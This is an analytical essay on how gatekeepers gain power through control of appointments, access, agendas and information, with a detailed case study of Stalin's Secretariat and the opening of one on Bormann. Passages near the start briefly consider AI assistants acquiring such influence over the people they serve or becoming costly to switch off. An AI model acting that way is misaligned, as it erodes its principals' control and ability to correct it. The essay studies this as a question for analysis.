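# Control over appointments and access to leaders as a route to power, and whether AI systems could take it

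## What gatekeepers control and how that can become power

A gatekeeper is a person who decides which people, papers and messages reach a leader. A leader here is anyone whose decisions, time and signature other people want, such as a ruler, president, minister or chief executive. Gatekeepers tend to hold posts that look clerical, such as private secretary or scheduler, and most are unknown outside their organization. A few gained great power. Joseph Stalin ran the office that handled staffing and paperwork for the Soviet Communist Party before he came to rule the country, and Martin Bormann controlled much of the traffic of papers and visitors to Adolf Hitler. Historians dispute how much of either man's power came from his post. How much power such posts give is now also a practical question, because AI assistants do part of a gatekeeper's work. An AI assistant is an AI system with access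 to a person's mail, calendar or files that sorts, drafts, schedules or recommends for them.

Sociologists use the word more widely. *The Impact of Status Differences on Gatekeeping* (Corra, 2014) defines gatekeepers as people who control access to benefits they do not own. Its historical example is the chamberlain, who could charge for an audience with the king. Its modern example is a factory worker in charge of a tool cage. He served the sociologist Michael Burawoy after all the long-term workers until Burawoy gave him a ham.

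### Ten places and several hundred requests

Suppose a minister has time for ten meetings on a Tuesday and 300 people have asked for one. However the ten are chosen, 290 people will not get a meeting. Reading the requests at two minutes each would take the minister ten hours, so an official reads them instead. The official's work is *triage*, which means sorting incoming requests into those passed on, those answered without the leader and those dropped.

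President Barack Obama's mail went through a process of this kind. In his first week in office, Obama asked for ten letters a day from the public. Mike Kelleher, who chose them at the time, explained the method in the Obama Presidential Library's *Inside the White House* (2009). Paper mail alone came to 65,000 letters a week. Staff pulled out letters that were representative of the mail, related to the news, and compelling. Kelleher picked ten of these and took them to the president's personal secretary. Fiona Reeves later had the same task. According to CBS News' *Dear Mr. President*, she read 200 to 400 finalists a day out of some 10 million messages a year. That is about 27,000 a day, so her team had screened out roughly 99 in every hundred before Reeves chose any.

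The letters about health insurance had some effect on Obama without anyone in the correspondence office having to advise him on the subject. He called them "a powerful motivator" in the push for health reform. The size of the effect is harder to judge because he was already pursuing the reform, and letters were chosen partly because their subjects were in the news. The selection may well have strengthened a decision he had already made. Obama had also set the terms of the selection himself, and Reeves recalled that he wanted representative letters and was clear that he did not want ten from admirers.

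### Appointments, access, agendas and information

A gatekeeper may control up to four things, each of which can change a decision without anyone giving an order. Suppose the same minister must decide by Friday whether to close a small hospital. Her private secretary wants it closed but has no authority over hospitals.

*Appointment power* is the ability to choose who fills posts, or to draw up the list from which others choose. Suppose a minister asks her secretary for three names to chair a quick review of whether to close a hospital, and all three people listed have closed hospitals before. The minister chooses freely among them and the chair works in good faith, but the review still recommends closure. Appointments also last longer than anything else a gatekeeper handles. A mayor who fails to get a meeting this week can ask again next week, but an official may stay in post for years.

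*Access control* means deciding who meets or speaks to the leader, when and for how long. For example, a secretary might give the finance director half an hour on Monday and the town's mayor ten minutes on Friday, after the press office has drafted the announcement. Such small adjustments are routine. Gregory Lorjuste, who directed scheduling for Obama, described them in Slate's *Every Second Counts for the President's Director of Scheduling* (2016). Department heads sent him written proposals listing the event's title, preferred time, attendees and press arrangements. He spent about 45 minutes each morning on email and these proposals, editing them as he went. He might decide that fifteen minutes was unrealistic for an event with fifty people, or that another event would fit better on a Wednesday. Obama did three to five things on a typical day. Others had to sign off on an event before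 it became final, and some of the ideas came from Obama himself.

Time that looks free may not be open to outsiders. Axios' *President Donald Trump Private Schedules* show an afternoon in November 2018 when three and a quarter hours between 1:30 and 5:45 went to blocks marked "executive time", with no topic or staff member listed. The remaining hour held a policy session, a photograph with interns and a fifteen-minute meeting on a criminal justice bill, the First Step Act. Each of these had a named "project officer", the person or office responsible for it. For the meeting on the bill, it was Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. On a schedule like this, someone who wants to see the president is better off finding a sponsor on the staff first.

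*Agenda control* means deciding which questions come up for decision, in what form and with which options. For example, a secretary can give a minister a paper that offers only a choice between closing a hospital in spring and closing it in autumn. The minister can still decide to keep it open, but she has to think of that option herself, and she may have many other papers to read that evening. A gatekeeper can also keep a question off the agenda, which leaves no decision for historians to examine. Committees can be influenced in similar ways. Charles Plott and Michael Levine took up the problem when their flying club had to vote on which aircraft to keep for its members. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that within a certain range of circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

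Gatekeepers can control what a leader learns before making a decision and how it is worded. For example, a secretary might summarise a proposal with the annual saving on the first page and the longer ambulance journeys in an annex. Leaders can correct for this when they know the subject, but they have more trouble when it is new to them. Andrew Pettigrew examined such a case in *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), in which a gatekeeper filtered information while an organisation was deciding on an innovation. He argued that the uncertainty of such decisions gives gatekeepers more room to filter.

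These controls work better together. A secretary who buried the ambulance journeys but kept the mayor's meeting on Monday would risk the mayor bringing the journeys up. Little in the example would look improper to an outsider. A secretary with no opinion about the hospital might have produced the same diary because the finance director asked first. A skewed outcome is therefore weak evidence of a gatekeeper's intentions, whether the gatekeeper is a person or software.

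### Borrowed power and power of one's own

The secretary in the example has a good deal of influence over the hospital and could lose all of it by Wednesday if the minister chose another secretary. The sociologist Richard Emerson supplied a way of describing this position. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person powerful without saying over whom, and treated power as a property of a relation between two parties. One party depends on another to the extent that it wants something the other controls, and depends less if it can get the same thing elsewhere. Power is the other side of that dependence:

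P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. This also holds in reverse, so each party can have some power over the other.

The secretary's power over the mayor depends on whether the mayor can reach the minister another way. A mayor with the minister's private telephone number hardly needs the secretary. Corra reports the same condition from earlier research with David Willer, which found that gatekeepers can collect a fee only if they monopolise access, and that where there are several of them they must organise a shared monopoly. Hadley (2015), who had managed a British minister's diary, knew civil servants who were very wary of ministers telephoning or emailing officials directly. Hadley liked ministers who did this, but still wanted the private office to listen in or receive a copy.

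The secretary usually depends on the minister more than the minister depends on the secretary, because many people could sort the minister's three hundred requests, but the secretary needs this particular minister. *Dependent power* is influence that lasts only as long as the leader continues to grant it. An *independent base* is the support, offices or resources that a gatekeeper would keep if the leader died or turned hostile. Neither term describes how much influence a person has on a given day. A favourite with dependent power may outrank every minister in the government and still lose that influence as soon as the leader dies.

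Emerson listed four changes that bring an unequal relation closer to balance, and a gatekeeper might try any of them. He can come to care less about what the leader has to give. He can build an independent base by finding other sources of it, such as a second office, a following in the party or money. He can make himself more valuable to the leader, or he can deprive the leader of alternatives by getting rival advisers removed. These last two can produce enormous influence, but it still depends on the leader. Of the four things that a gatekeeper controls, appointments look the easiest to turn into an independent base, because appointees keep their posts after the leader has gone, whereas control over access to him becomes useless. Appointees may not feel any loyalty to the person who proposed them, however, and much of the argument about Stalin concerns this question.

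In principle, leaders can take this power back. The Institute for Government's *Managing your diary* (2023), a guide for British ministers from a London think tank, advises that the private office runs the diary but the minister is in charge of it. The former ministers it quotes found this harder in practice. George Eustice, a former environment secretary, recalled that officials "take over the entire diary". Philip Hammond, a former chancellor, warned that civil servants would fill it with rubbish unless the minister took control immediately. Both men describe what happens by default, without any plot, when a busy person does not say what he wants. Most gatekeepers' influence probably begins this way.

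The private office is itself under pressure, so a diary manager's decisions often reflect other people's power. Hadley mentions charities, businesses, unions and campaign groups competing for time with a minister who might be at the office only from Monday afternoon to Thursday lunchtime. Hadley also mentions senior ministers who pulled rank and sent a junior to a debate in their place.

### The post or the person

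One question is whether the post gave people like Stalin and Bormann their power, or whether they were already powerful, or unusually able and determined, and turned a post that would have stayed clerical under someone else into a source of power. Both patterns exist. The attendant in the tool cage had no standing apart from that job. Corra points out that patrons in ancient societies could act as gatekeepers because they already held a privileged position, and that they then grew richer from their clients' gifts.

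The sociologist David Mechanic traced the power of secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates to their control over people, information and what he called instrumentalities (roughly, the equipment and means that others need for their work). He thought this power depended on both features of the position, such as how central it is and how easily the organisation could replace its occupant, and features of the person, such as effort, skill, interest and willingness to use power.

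Whether an AI system could gain a gatekeeper's influence depends partly on whether that influence comes from the post or the person. If it comes mostly from the post, an AI assistant that handles an executive's calendar, inbox and hiring may acquire some of it just by filling that role, whether or not the assistant has anything like ambition. If it comes mostly from the person, through friendships, favours, patience and a wish to rise, then it matters which of these an AI system has or could imitate. An assistant that its owner can switch off in a minute has dependent power at most, unless switching it off has become very disruptive or it has obtained resources that would remain after it was switched off.

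### What different kinds of evidence can show

Case histories are the best source on the order of events. Historians can use letters, minutes and visitors' books to show that a gatekeeper held back a particular paper on a particular day and that the leader then decided without it, but not how often this happens. Comparing several holders of the same post helps to separate the effect of the post from that of the person. If one secretary became a dictator and the three before him did not, the post alone is a poor explanation. But there are always few holders to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

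Statistics cover more people in less depth. Ministers' published diaries, for example, can be used to count who got meetings, but an analysis in Tourism Ticker (2026), a travel industry news site, found that these counts are an incomplete guide to influence. Groups in favour of low-carbon transport were a minority in the diaries during a period that included substantial efforts to reshape transport around that aim. Policy had moved a long way without those groups dominating the meetings. Ministers may also use meetings to promote their own plans, in which case access is a result of policy rather than a cause of it.

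An agenda setter's power in a formal model can depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and only observation can show which assumptions fit a real committee. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* summarizes theory in which an agenda setter is close to a dictator if everyone votes sincerely, but much weaker if everyone votes strategically. The article then shows that the setter's influence grows again, even with strategic voters, once the model includes the full range of agendas that parliaments use.

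Laboratory tests are better at establishing cause, because a researcher can change one thing at random, hold everything else fixed and see what difference it makes. This is easy with an AI model, which can sort the same invented inbox a thousand times with only one sender's name changed. The weakness is that laboratory conditions differ from real life. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module* notes that laboratory experiments on people usually have to use whoever is willing or obliged to take part. Field observation studies people or systems at their actual work, but the researcher gives up most of the control.

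The historical evidence in particular is biased because people remember the famous gatekeepers for having succeeded. If a thousand private secretaries controlled access to a leader and ten of them became powerful, biographers would write about the ten. A reader would find control of access in every biography and conclude that it leads to power, even though the other 990 secretaries had the same control and gained little from it. Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that this problem affects real research. She tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. Successful cases can still show that controlling access is not necessary for gaining power, since one person who rose without it would prove that, but they cannot show that it is sufficient.

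Collecting every known case does not fully solve the problem either. Waldner and Smith argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even data on all existing countries can mislead if the factor under study affects which countries survive. The same bias can distort studies of courts and governments. If a gatekeeper kept bad news from a ruler and the ruler fell within the year, the episode may have left few papers behind, and a list of long reigns would omit it. Records are often thinner still for secretaries who served quietly and retired, although a fair comparison needs their careers most.

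## Stalin and the Party Secretariat, 1922 to 1929

Joseph Stalin became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922. By the end of 1929 he had defeated all his rivals for the party leadership. Many historians argue that he used his control of appointments to build an independent base of power, putting his own people into provincial posts, and that they kept him in office. But a historian who has since read the Secretariat's files found little sign that it chose people for their loyalty to him.

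### The party's central bodies

On paper, party members chose their leaders through a series of elections. Members elected delegates to local conferences, provincial conferences elected delegates to a national congress, and the congress elected a Central Committee. In April 1923 the Central Committee had 27 members and met once every two months, which was too seldom to run a country, so smaller bodies did that. The Eighth Congress approved two of them in March 1919, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Communist Party Building*. The Political Bureau, or *Politburo*, decided policy. The Organizational Bureau, or *Orgburo*, managed the party's growing staff. The *Secretariat* consisted of a few full-time secretaries and the departments beneath them, which handled staffing and paperwork and prepared decisions. The Central Committee elected the members of all three bodies, so whoever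 had a majority on the Committee could control them.

Stalin belonged to the Politburo, the Orgburo and the Secretariat. Unlike a minister's private secretary, he had a vote in the Politburo, whose papers his staff handled.

The post looked modest at the time. Pravda's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922), a short notice in the party newspaper, named Stalin and his two fellow secretaries, Vyacheslav Molotov and Valerian Kuibyshev, and listed the hours when callers could see them, from noon to three each day. Stalin's days were Tuesday, Friday and Saturday. The Central Committee had asked for such a timetable, acting on a text by Vladimir Lenin, who led the party and the government. In that text, *Draft Decision for the Plenum of the C.C., R.C.P.(B.)*, written on 3 April 1922, Lenin told the secretaries to take on only "major tasks of a principled nature" and leave everything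 else to assistants. He also told Stalin to find deputies for his work in government offices, and later that month Stalin gave up the ministry that inspected the others, which freed much of his time for the party post.

Earlier secretaries had gained little from the same job. Boris Souvarine, a French communist who later wrote a biography of Stalin, described the job as sending and receiving the post, filing documents and issuing circulars.

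### Recording and assigning people

The Secretariat's records and assignment department, known by its Russian abbreviation, *Uchraspred*, handled staffing. *Nomenclature Embryo* (Elizarov, 2020), a study of party files from Soviet Belarus, dates the department's founding to April 1919. The department kept records on party workers and assigned them to posts in the party, the trade unions, government and industry. Its Belarusian counterpart mostly responded to requests for staff from committees and offices, and was supposed to weigh each candidate's past work, age, education, political understanding and administrative skill.

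Moscow left some appointments to provincial committees. A 1922 instruction sorted responsible officials into provincial, district and parish grades. Local committees could not change the list of posts in each grade, but the provincial committee made the appointments and transfers in the upper two. It could also remove an official from a government department if that department agreed or the Central Committee approved.

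The idea that whoever sets policy must also assign people to posts predates Stalin. Lenin asked the Ninth Congress in 1920 how anyone could lead without assigning people. Boldovsky and Pivovarov, in *Nomenklatura Policy of the Central Committee*, quote him making the same point in March 1922, when he told the Eleventh Congress that a Central Committee without the right to assign people could not direct policy.

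Stalin set out the doctrine more fully in his report to the Twelfth Congress in April 1923 (*The Twelfth Congress of the R.C.P. (B.)*). He argued that a correct policy was only half the matter, and that the party also had to fill posts with people who understood its directives and could accept them as their own. Until then Uchraspred had dealt only with party committees in the provinces and districts, and Stalin wanted it to cover every branch of administration and the management of industry. It had started by registering about 1,300 factory managers. Only 29 per cent were party members, but these members ran the largest plants, with over 300,000 workers between them. In his reply to the debate, Stalin called the assignment departments the best means for the party to "keep hold of all the threads of our economy".

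He said all this openly and remarked that no speaker had criticised the proposals. He also admitted that the Central Committee had not met the previous congress's order to move at least a thousand party workers out of Moscow. Officials had registered about 1,500 people but moved only 700, of whom the districts judged 300 more or less suitable.

Later in 1923, the party introduced formal lists, each called a *nomenklatura*, of posts that could be filled only with the approval of a given party body. A commission under Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, another of Stalin's close associates, drew up the Central Committee's lists, and the Orgburo approved the first twelve. According to Elizarov, the Orgburo's decree of November 1923 required the Central Committee to confirm every appointment to posts on one list. For posts on another, it let ministries make their own choice but required them to notify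 Uchraspred beforehand. Ministries could fill the remaining responsible posts themselves and report afterwards.

These rules gave the party's central offices a veto over important jobs throughout the state, but did not settle who within those offices would use it. In *Leaders and Their Institutions*, Rees found from the archives that the Politburo confirmed a vast number of the appointments, most of which the Orgburo had already processed. An official on the list might owe his post to Stalin, to another Politburo member, to the ministry that had proposed him or to a clerk working from a card index.

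### Routing draft decisions

The Secretariat also handled the papers on which the Politburo based its decisions. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, reconstructed the procedure for the late 1920s and the 1930s. A ministry or senior politician who wanted a decision had to submit a draft resolution with the question. The Secretariat then either put the draft to the next formal Politburo session or circulated it for members to vote on separately. The Politburo could accept the draft, drop it, postpone it or send it for rewriting, usually to a small commission that had about five days. After approval, the Secretariat sent the relevant parts to the people who needed them. It also sent the minutes to all Central Committee members, who had to return them after reading.

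The choice between a session and a circulated vote was a form of agenda control. At a session, one member's doubts could prompt another's, but a member who received a draft by circulation answered alone. Rees notes that members had the right to object in circulated votes but seem to have used it very rarely. By Wheatcroft's count, decisions made outside formal sessions rose from about 19 per cent of all Politburo decisions in 1922 to 40 per cent in 1926 and 53 per cent in 1929. Some of this increase was probably a response to workload, because the yearly total rose from about 1,600 decisions to 2,250 over the same period.

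The Secretariat had less control over what the drafts contained. Boris Bazhanov, secretary to the Politburo in the early 1920s, claimed that he had written most of the complex ones himself. If so, Wheatcroft observes, the Secretariat would have made the real decisions and the Politburo would merely have approved them. The archives show that by the late 1920s other bodies, often ministries, were writing the first drafts. Bazhanov's claim may still be partly true of the earlier years he was describing.

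Two episodes in Rees show how procedure could help Stalin against colleagues of equal rank. Between 1923 and 1925 Leon Trotsky, his best-known rival, complained repeatedly that Stalin and his allies settled important questions before the Politburo met. In 1928 the "Right" in the Politburo resisted Stalin's turn to harsher economic policies. Leading members of the party's disciplinary body, the Central Control Commission, attended Politburo meetings but normally could not vote. Stalin used his position as General Secretary to give them a vote, and outmanoeuvred the Right.

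### Lenin's warning and the Declaration of the 46

Lenin gave the first known warning about the post in notes he dictated in December 1922 and January 1923, when he was seriously ill. He wrote that Stalin had gathered immense power as General Secretary and proposed that the party find a way to remove him. *Ego and Politics in Stalin's Autocracy* attributes the proposal partly to Stalin's character, especially his animosity towards people who had crossed him.

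Historians disagree about these notes, which became known as Lenin's Testament. *The Leader and the System* (David-Fox, 2016) compares how two recent biographies of Stalin treat them. Stephen Kotkin suspects that Lenin's wife, his secretaries and perhaps Trotsky concocted parts of the text. If so, the people around a sick leader had used their control of his words against Stalin, another gatekeeper. Oleg Khlevniuk has no doubt that Lenin turned against Stalin. He thinks Lenin was rebalancing power among his colleagues, as he often did, and probably did not mean to drive Stalin out of the leadership altogether. David-Fox leans towards Khlevniuk, partly because no leading Bolshevik challenged the notes in the 1920s, although Stalin had good reason to want them discredited.

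If the notes are genuine, they date from when Stalin had been General Secretary for about nine months, which is little time to fill the provinces with followers. Lenin may have been thinking of the combination of posts Stalin held, or of how Stalin was already using them.

In the autumn of 1923, 46 party members, many of them senior officials, made a fuller complaint in a secret letter to the Politburo, the *Declaration of the 46* (1923). Much of it concerned the economy, but the signatories also wrote that ordinary members no longer chose the delegates to conferences and congresses. The secretaries chose them "to an ever greater degree", and these delegates then chose the committees above the secretaries. They added that members with doubts had become afraid to voice them at meetings, or even in private unless they fully trusted the listener.

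Two of the first to sign the letter, Yevgeny Preobrazhensky and Leonid Serebriakov, had been secretaries of the Central Committee, so they were well placed to know how delegates were chosen. The signatories also had an interest in the complaint, as critics of the leadership who were losing ground. They blamed a "fractional dictatorship" that had developed since the Tenth Congress of 1921, without naming Stalin, and admitted that many of them had chosen not to resist it because they thought it a necessary temporary measure. Several signed with reservations. Mikhail Boguslavsky found some exaggeration in the passage on the party's internal life, and Andrei Bubnov rejected several of its descriptions. The letter is good evidence that delegate selection had become a grievance by 1923, but weaker evidence that one man controlled it.

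### The circular flow of power

The American historian Robert Daniels turned observations of this kind into a model, which he called a *circular flow of power*. It has four links:

1. The Secretariat recommends people for the post of provincial party secretary, and can transfer them.
2. The provincial secretary arranges for reliable people to represent the province at the national congress.
3. The congress delegates elect the Central Committee.
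4. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, the Orgburo and the Secretariat, including the General Secretary who made the recommendations.

*Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris 2009, first published in 2005) describes the bargain that historians usually assume, in which Stalin gave the provincial secretaries their posts and security in them, and they voted for him in return.

There is good evidence that the centre recommended people for posts. Secretaries at each level owed their posts to "recommendations" from the level above, up to the Secretariat. In his 1923 speech, Stalin said that early in 1922 the Central Committee had "compelled" the Georgian party "against its will" to accept Budu Mdivani and his associates. By Stalin's count, Mdivani had won only about 18 of 122 votes at the party's congress. The Central Committee later recalled some of the group for disobeying it. Moscow could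 evidently place people in elected bodies and remove them. But Mdivani went on to oppose Stalin's policy in public, which shows that an imposed official might feel little gratitude.

*Projecting Bolshevik Unity, Ritualizing Party Debate* (Takiguchi, 2012) gives the fullest account of how delegates were chosen, using the files of the Thirteenth Congress of May 1924. The Central Committee had to approve the date of each local conference and sent members of the Central Control Commission to supervise some of them. Most regional conferences then approved a list of delegates that local officials had drawn up. At Arkhangelsk, in the far north, officials named three people for the region's three seats, and someone in the hall proposed a fourth. Each of the official candidates received more than 100 votes, while the fourth received ten, with 87 against and twelve abstentions.

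The congress's Mandate Commission could also reduce a delegate with irregular papers to a speaking role without a vote, or exclude him. Trotsky, who called the whole process a "mockery of elections", attended without a vote. Of the 748 voting delegates, nearly 500 (65.3 per cent, up from 55 per cent a year earlier) were full-time party workers, whose jobs depended on the party's staffing system.

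Voting in tiers would have hurt the opposition even without such pressure. If 30 per cent of the members in every province supported Trotsky and each provincial conference chose all its delegates by majority vote, his supporters could lose every seat. Takiguchi notes that support for Trotsky was still strong among urban workers and students in the debates of 1923 and 1924, but rarely appeared at regional level. Either manipulation by the secretaries or majority voting alone would produce this pattern.

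The third link may have mattered most in 1923, when Stalin asked the congress to enlarge the Central Committee to at least forty members. His stated reason was that its experienced core of 10 to 15 people was ageing and losing touch with local work. He also said, of a recent meeting, that the intervention of people "from the districts often decides the whole matter". Having more provincial officials on the committee would give them a bigger say in disputes among the leaders, which would help Stalin only if they sided with him.

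The evidence from 1924 fits the model only in part, because the system then served three men. Stalin was allied with Grigory Zinoviev, who headed the party in Leningrad, and Lev Kamenev, who headed it in Moscow. The Politburo instructed the three to examine the draft policy statements for the congress, and any draft they agreed on went out in the Central Committee's name. All three benefited from an obedient congress. A local boss could also use the same system for himself. When Zinoviev broke with Stalin in 1925, the Leningrad delegates followed Zinoviev.

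### What the Secretariat's files show

The strongest challenge to the model comes from *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris 2017). James Harris, a British historian, worked through the Secretariat's own records and found very little evidence that Stalin used the office to appoint people for their loyalty to him. The party grew from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, many of them with little education. The Secretariat could barely cope with keeping records on these people and staffing a rapidly expanding network of regional organisations. One document in its files describes officials as assigning people "completely blindly".

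According to Elizarov, party bodies in Belarus assigned 2,584 people between April and December 1923, and an inspector from Moscow reported that a significant group of them had moved seven or eight times. In the town of Vitebsk, 1,258 of the 1,443 party members passed through the assignment system in a year. The Belarusian records office admitted that committees often picked people "by eye", which led to frequent bad appointments and further transfers. Most of the movement was local. The Central Committee in Moscow had sent only 66 of the 788 people who came up for assignment by the Belarusian party's central office between May and September 1922.

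This is strong evidence against the idea that Stalin packed the whole party with followers, but weaker evidence against Daniels's model, which depends only on the provincial secretaries. Stalin's 1923 report gave figures for 57 provinces and three regions. An office that assigned thousands of minor officials blindly could still have chosen about sixty secretaries carefully. Refuting the model would require evidence from the files that loyalty to Stalin was unimportant in those appointments.

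*Joseph Stalin*, Davies and Harris's introduction to a volume of new research, summarises Harris's view that the Secretariat was valuable to Stalin mainly for its information about what party officials needed and wanted. Many officials disliked open debate and contested elections within the party because these threatened their positions. Stalin encouraged this dislike and used it to harass his rivals and limit the spread of their ideas. A large proportion of party officials then voted for him because they thought he served their interests.

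Stalin's speech of April 1923 supports this reading. He told the congress that he had read letters from the provincial committees with concern at first, but ten months later "with pleasure, with joy". He defended the committees against mockery in the press and called them the main bulwark of the party. Critics complained about the committees' constant quarrels, but Stalin attributed nine-tenths of the quarrelling to a healthy wish to form a solid leading group. This was a very favourable way to describe a provincial secretary's efforts to get rid of local opponents.

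Local officials obeyed Moscow, but they also invited its involvement for their own purposes. Before the 1924 congress, the party committee in Tambov asked the Central Committee to send one of its members to speak at the local conference, and many other committees made similar requests. The committee in Donetsk wanted two speakers, arguing that an organisation of up to 30,000 members deserved them. According to Takiguchi, a senior visitor helped local leaders win their own members over to the Central Committee's position.

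In both accounts, provincial officials support Stalin and he protects their positions, but the accounts differ over who depends on whom. In Daniels's model, the secretary needs Stalin because Stalin gave him the job and can take it away. In Harris's account, Stalin also needs the secretaries, who might support someone else if he stopped serving them. In Emerson's terms, this gives them more power over him than they have in Daniels's model.

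A policy that hurt officials should help show whether they backed Stalin because they depended on him or because he served their interests. Dependent appointees would stay with him, while supporters with interests of their own might leave. Such a policy came at the end of the decade, when the First Five-Year Plan set officials impossible production targets. Davies and Harris report that officials became less sure that Stalin served their interests. But they had helped to destroy the party's internal democracy and could now do little. Their obedience after 1929 is therefore poor evidence of why they had backed him earlier.

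Even before the archives opened, "revisionist" historians of the late 1970s and 1980s had questioned whether Stalin could count on the personal loyalty of party officials. Graeme Gill's *The Origins of the Stalinist Political System*, published in 1990, described an elite that had unclear boundaries and was open to influence from below. That description is hard to reconcile with a single chain of command running from Stalin's office to the provinces.

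### Stalin's empty chair

Wheatcroft's attendance figures show that Stalin largely stopped attending Secretariat meetings, which one might not expect if the Secretariat was the source of his power.

| Year | Secretariat and Orgburo meetings | Stalin present | Politburo meetings | Stalin present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 122 | 94 | 80 | 79 |
| 1923 | 91 | 45 | 79 | 66 |
| 1924 | 87 | 32 | 76 | 59 |
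| 1925 | 75 | 33 | 54 | 46 |
| 1926 | 81 | 10 | 75 | 53 |
| 1927 | 78 | 4 | 67 | 45 |
| 1928 | 87 | 13 | 53 | 51 |
| 1929 | 85 | 1 | 51 | 49 |
| 1930 | 61 | 0 | 38 | 30 |

Stalin attended 77 per cent of the Secretariat and Orgburo meetings in 1922, about half in 1923 and 12 per cent in 1926. He went to most Politburo meetings in those years.

This makes sense on Harris's account. Most of the business was routine staffing for an overloaded system, and a politician with Stalin's ambitions had better uses for his time. He could learn what provincial officials wanted from their letters and reports without attending the meetings.

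Stalin attended the meetings most often in 1922 and 1923, when supporters of the circular flow say he was putting provincial secretaries in place. They can argue that this work was largely complete by 1926. He had also left allies in charge of the meetings, Molotov until December 1930 and then Kaganovich. Rees regards the absences as a sign that Stalin already had unique authority, but he also concludes from the archives that historians may have exaggerated the role of the two bodies.

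From 1924 onwards Stalin missed more than half of the meetings at which colleagues discussed staffing, which weakens the claim that he won by patient attention to personnel files year after year. If appointments still worked in his favour, they did so through Molotov and others, whose loyalty then needs explaining. Stalin did not choose all of the Secretariat's members either. Archontology, a reference site on office-holders, lists Grigory Yevdokimov, an ally of Zinoviev, as a secretary for three months in 1926. Nikolai Uglanov, who later sided with the Right, became a secretary in 1924. Bubnov became one in 1925, less than two years after signing the Declaration of the 46.

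Stalin may also have exercised power mainly outside formal meetings. Niels Erik Rosenfeldt argued in *Knowledge and Power* (1978) that the real centres of power were Stalin's private office, later headed by Alexander Poskrebyshev, and certain sub-departments of the Secretariat and Orgburo. He thought they shaped policy, checked that officials carried it out and controlled staff. If he was right, Stalin could miss the Secretariat's meetings and lose very little, because the important papers reached him anyway. But Rosenfeldt wrote before the archives opened and relied heavily on émigré accounts.

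### Policies, allies and opponents' mistakes

Stalin defeated his rivals one group at a time. In 1923 and 1924 he sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky. He then sided with Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1928 he turned on Bukharin and the Right. At each stage his allies brought supporters whom he had not appointed.

Stalin's opponents made his rise easier by attacking each other. In November 1924 Trotsky published an essay reminding the party that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed Lenin's decision to seize power in 1917. The essay gave them a new reason to stay with Stalin, and by January 1925 Trotsky had lost one of his most powerful posts. Kamenev had spent two years helping Stalin use the near-dictatorial powers of the General Secretary before he denounced them at the Fourteenth Congress in December 1925.

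Policy mattered as well. *Lenin's Succession*, an overview from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes Stalin's slogan of "socialism in one country" as an effective weapon against Trotsky, who seemed by contrast to lack faith in the Soviet Union's ability to manage alone. It also describes how Stalin was meanwhile bringing trusted supporters into the central offices and tightening his hold on provincial posts. Davies and Harris see growing evidence that policy debates mattered more in the struggle to succeed Lenin than historians had imagined, but they still call machine politics crucial.

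The two biographers whom David-Fox reviewed combine these explanations in different ways. Kotkin writes of a dictatorship built on the party apparatus, but he also treats Marxist ideas as a key source of Stalin's power. Khlevniuk concentrates on Stalin's methods of rule and his dealings with the small group at the top. Both reject the old picture of Stalin as a dull administrator whom cleverer men overlooked. Rees goes further, describing Stalin as the favourite to succeed Lenin among people who knew the leadership well. They valued his skill in political fights, his capacity for administrative work and his iron will.

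Stalin's earlier career offers a little evidence on whether the post or the person was decisive. He had also run the Commissariat of Nationalities, the ministry for the country's non-Russian peoples. The historian Jeremy Smith, in the volume that Davies and Harris edited, found that Stalin tried to build an institutional empire there too, but that the ministry did not give him an adequate power base. He got much further with the Secretariat, so the post must have contributed something. But earlier secretaries had gained little from it, which suggests that it needed an occupant with Stalin's abilities and his seat on the Politburo. The party's growth and Lenin's illness also made the office more valuable after 1922.

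### What the two sides still dispute

Hardly anyone now doubts that the Secretariat helped Stalin gain power. Historians disagree about whether he chose provincial secretaries for their loyalty to him, and whether they backed him because they owed him their posts or because his leadership suited them.

The Politburo's minutes list attendance, agendas and decisions, but Rees found that they record neither votes nor the positions that individuals took. Rees believed that no verbatim reports existed, but *Lenin's Brain*, by Gregory, discusses surviving transcripts of some leadership meetings. A transcript from September 1927 shows Stalin's side and its opponents still arguing openly and abusively, with Stalin's side winning as usual. Such a transcript can show how the leaders argued, but not why provincial officials had sent a majority that favoured one of them.

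The files on individual provincial secretaries would be more useful. For each one who held office between 1922 and 1925, a historian would want to know who proposed him, whether the province had wanted someone else, whether he had worked with Stalin before and how long he lasted. The historian could then compare these details with the side each secretary's delegation took at the Fourteenth Congress, where the leadership split in public. Finding that secretaries installed by Moscow supported Stalin much more often than those who had risen locally would considerably strengthen Daniels's model, while finding no difference would strengthen Harris's. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that Moscow sent its own people mainly to provinces where the opposition was already strong.

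Papers from Stalin's private office could test Rosenfeldt's suggestion that the important staffing decisions bypassed the formal meetings. Letters from the provinces would help explain why provincial secretaries voted for Stalin. A secretary who had asked Moscow for protection against local critics, and received it, had a reason to vote for Stalin even if someone else had appointed him to his post.

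## Martin Bormann and access to Hitler

Stalin could count on the votes of the provincial secretaries who backed him at a congress, but Martin Bormann had no such voters, because no body in Nazi Germany elected Hitler's closest officials or could protect them from him. Bormann ran the Nazi Party's head office from May 1941 and held the title of Secretary to the Führer from April 1943. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Martin Bormann* describes him as virtually unknown to the German public but a powerful force in internal politics. He came to control much of Hitler's civilian business, but the most powerful Nazis and the military kept their own access to Hitler, and Bormann mostly used his position to carry out what Hitler wanted. The evidence does not support the stronger claims of former colleagues, who later portrayed him as the man who had decided what Hitler saw and heard,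 or of accounts that make him the secret ruler of Germany.

### Hess's office and Hitler's money

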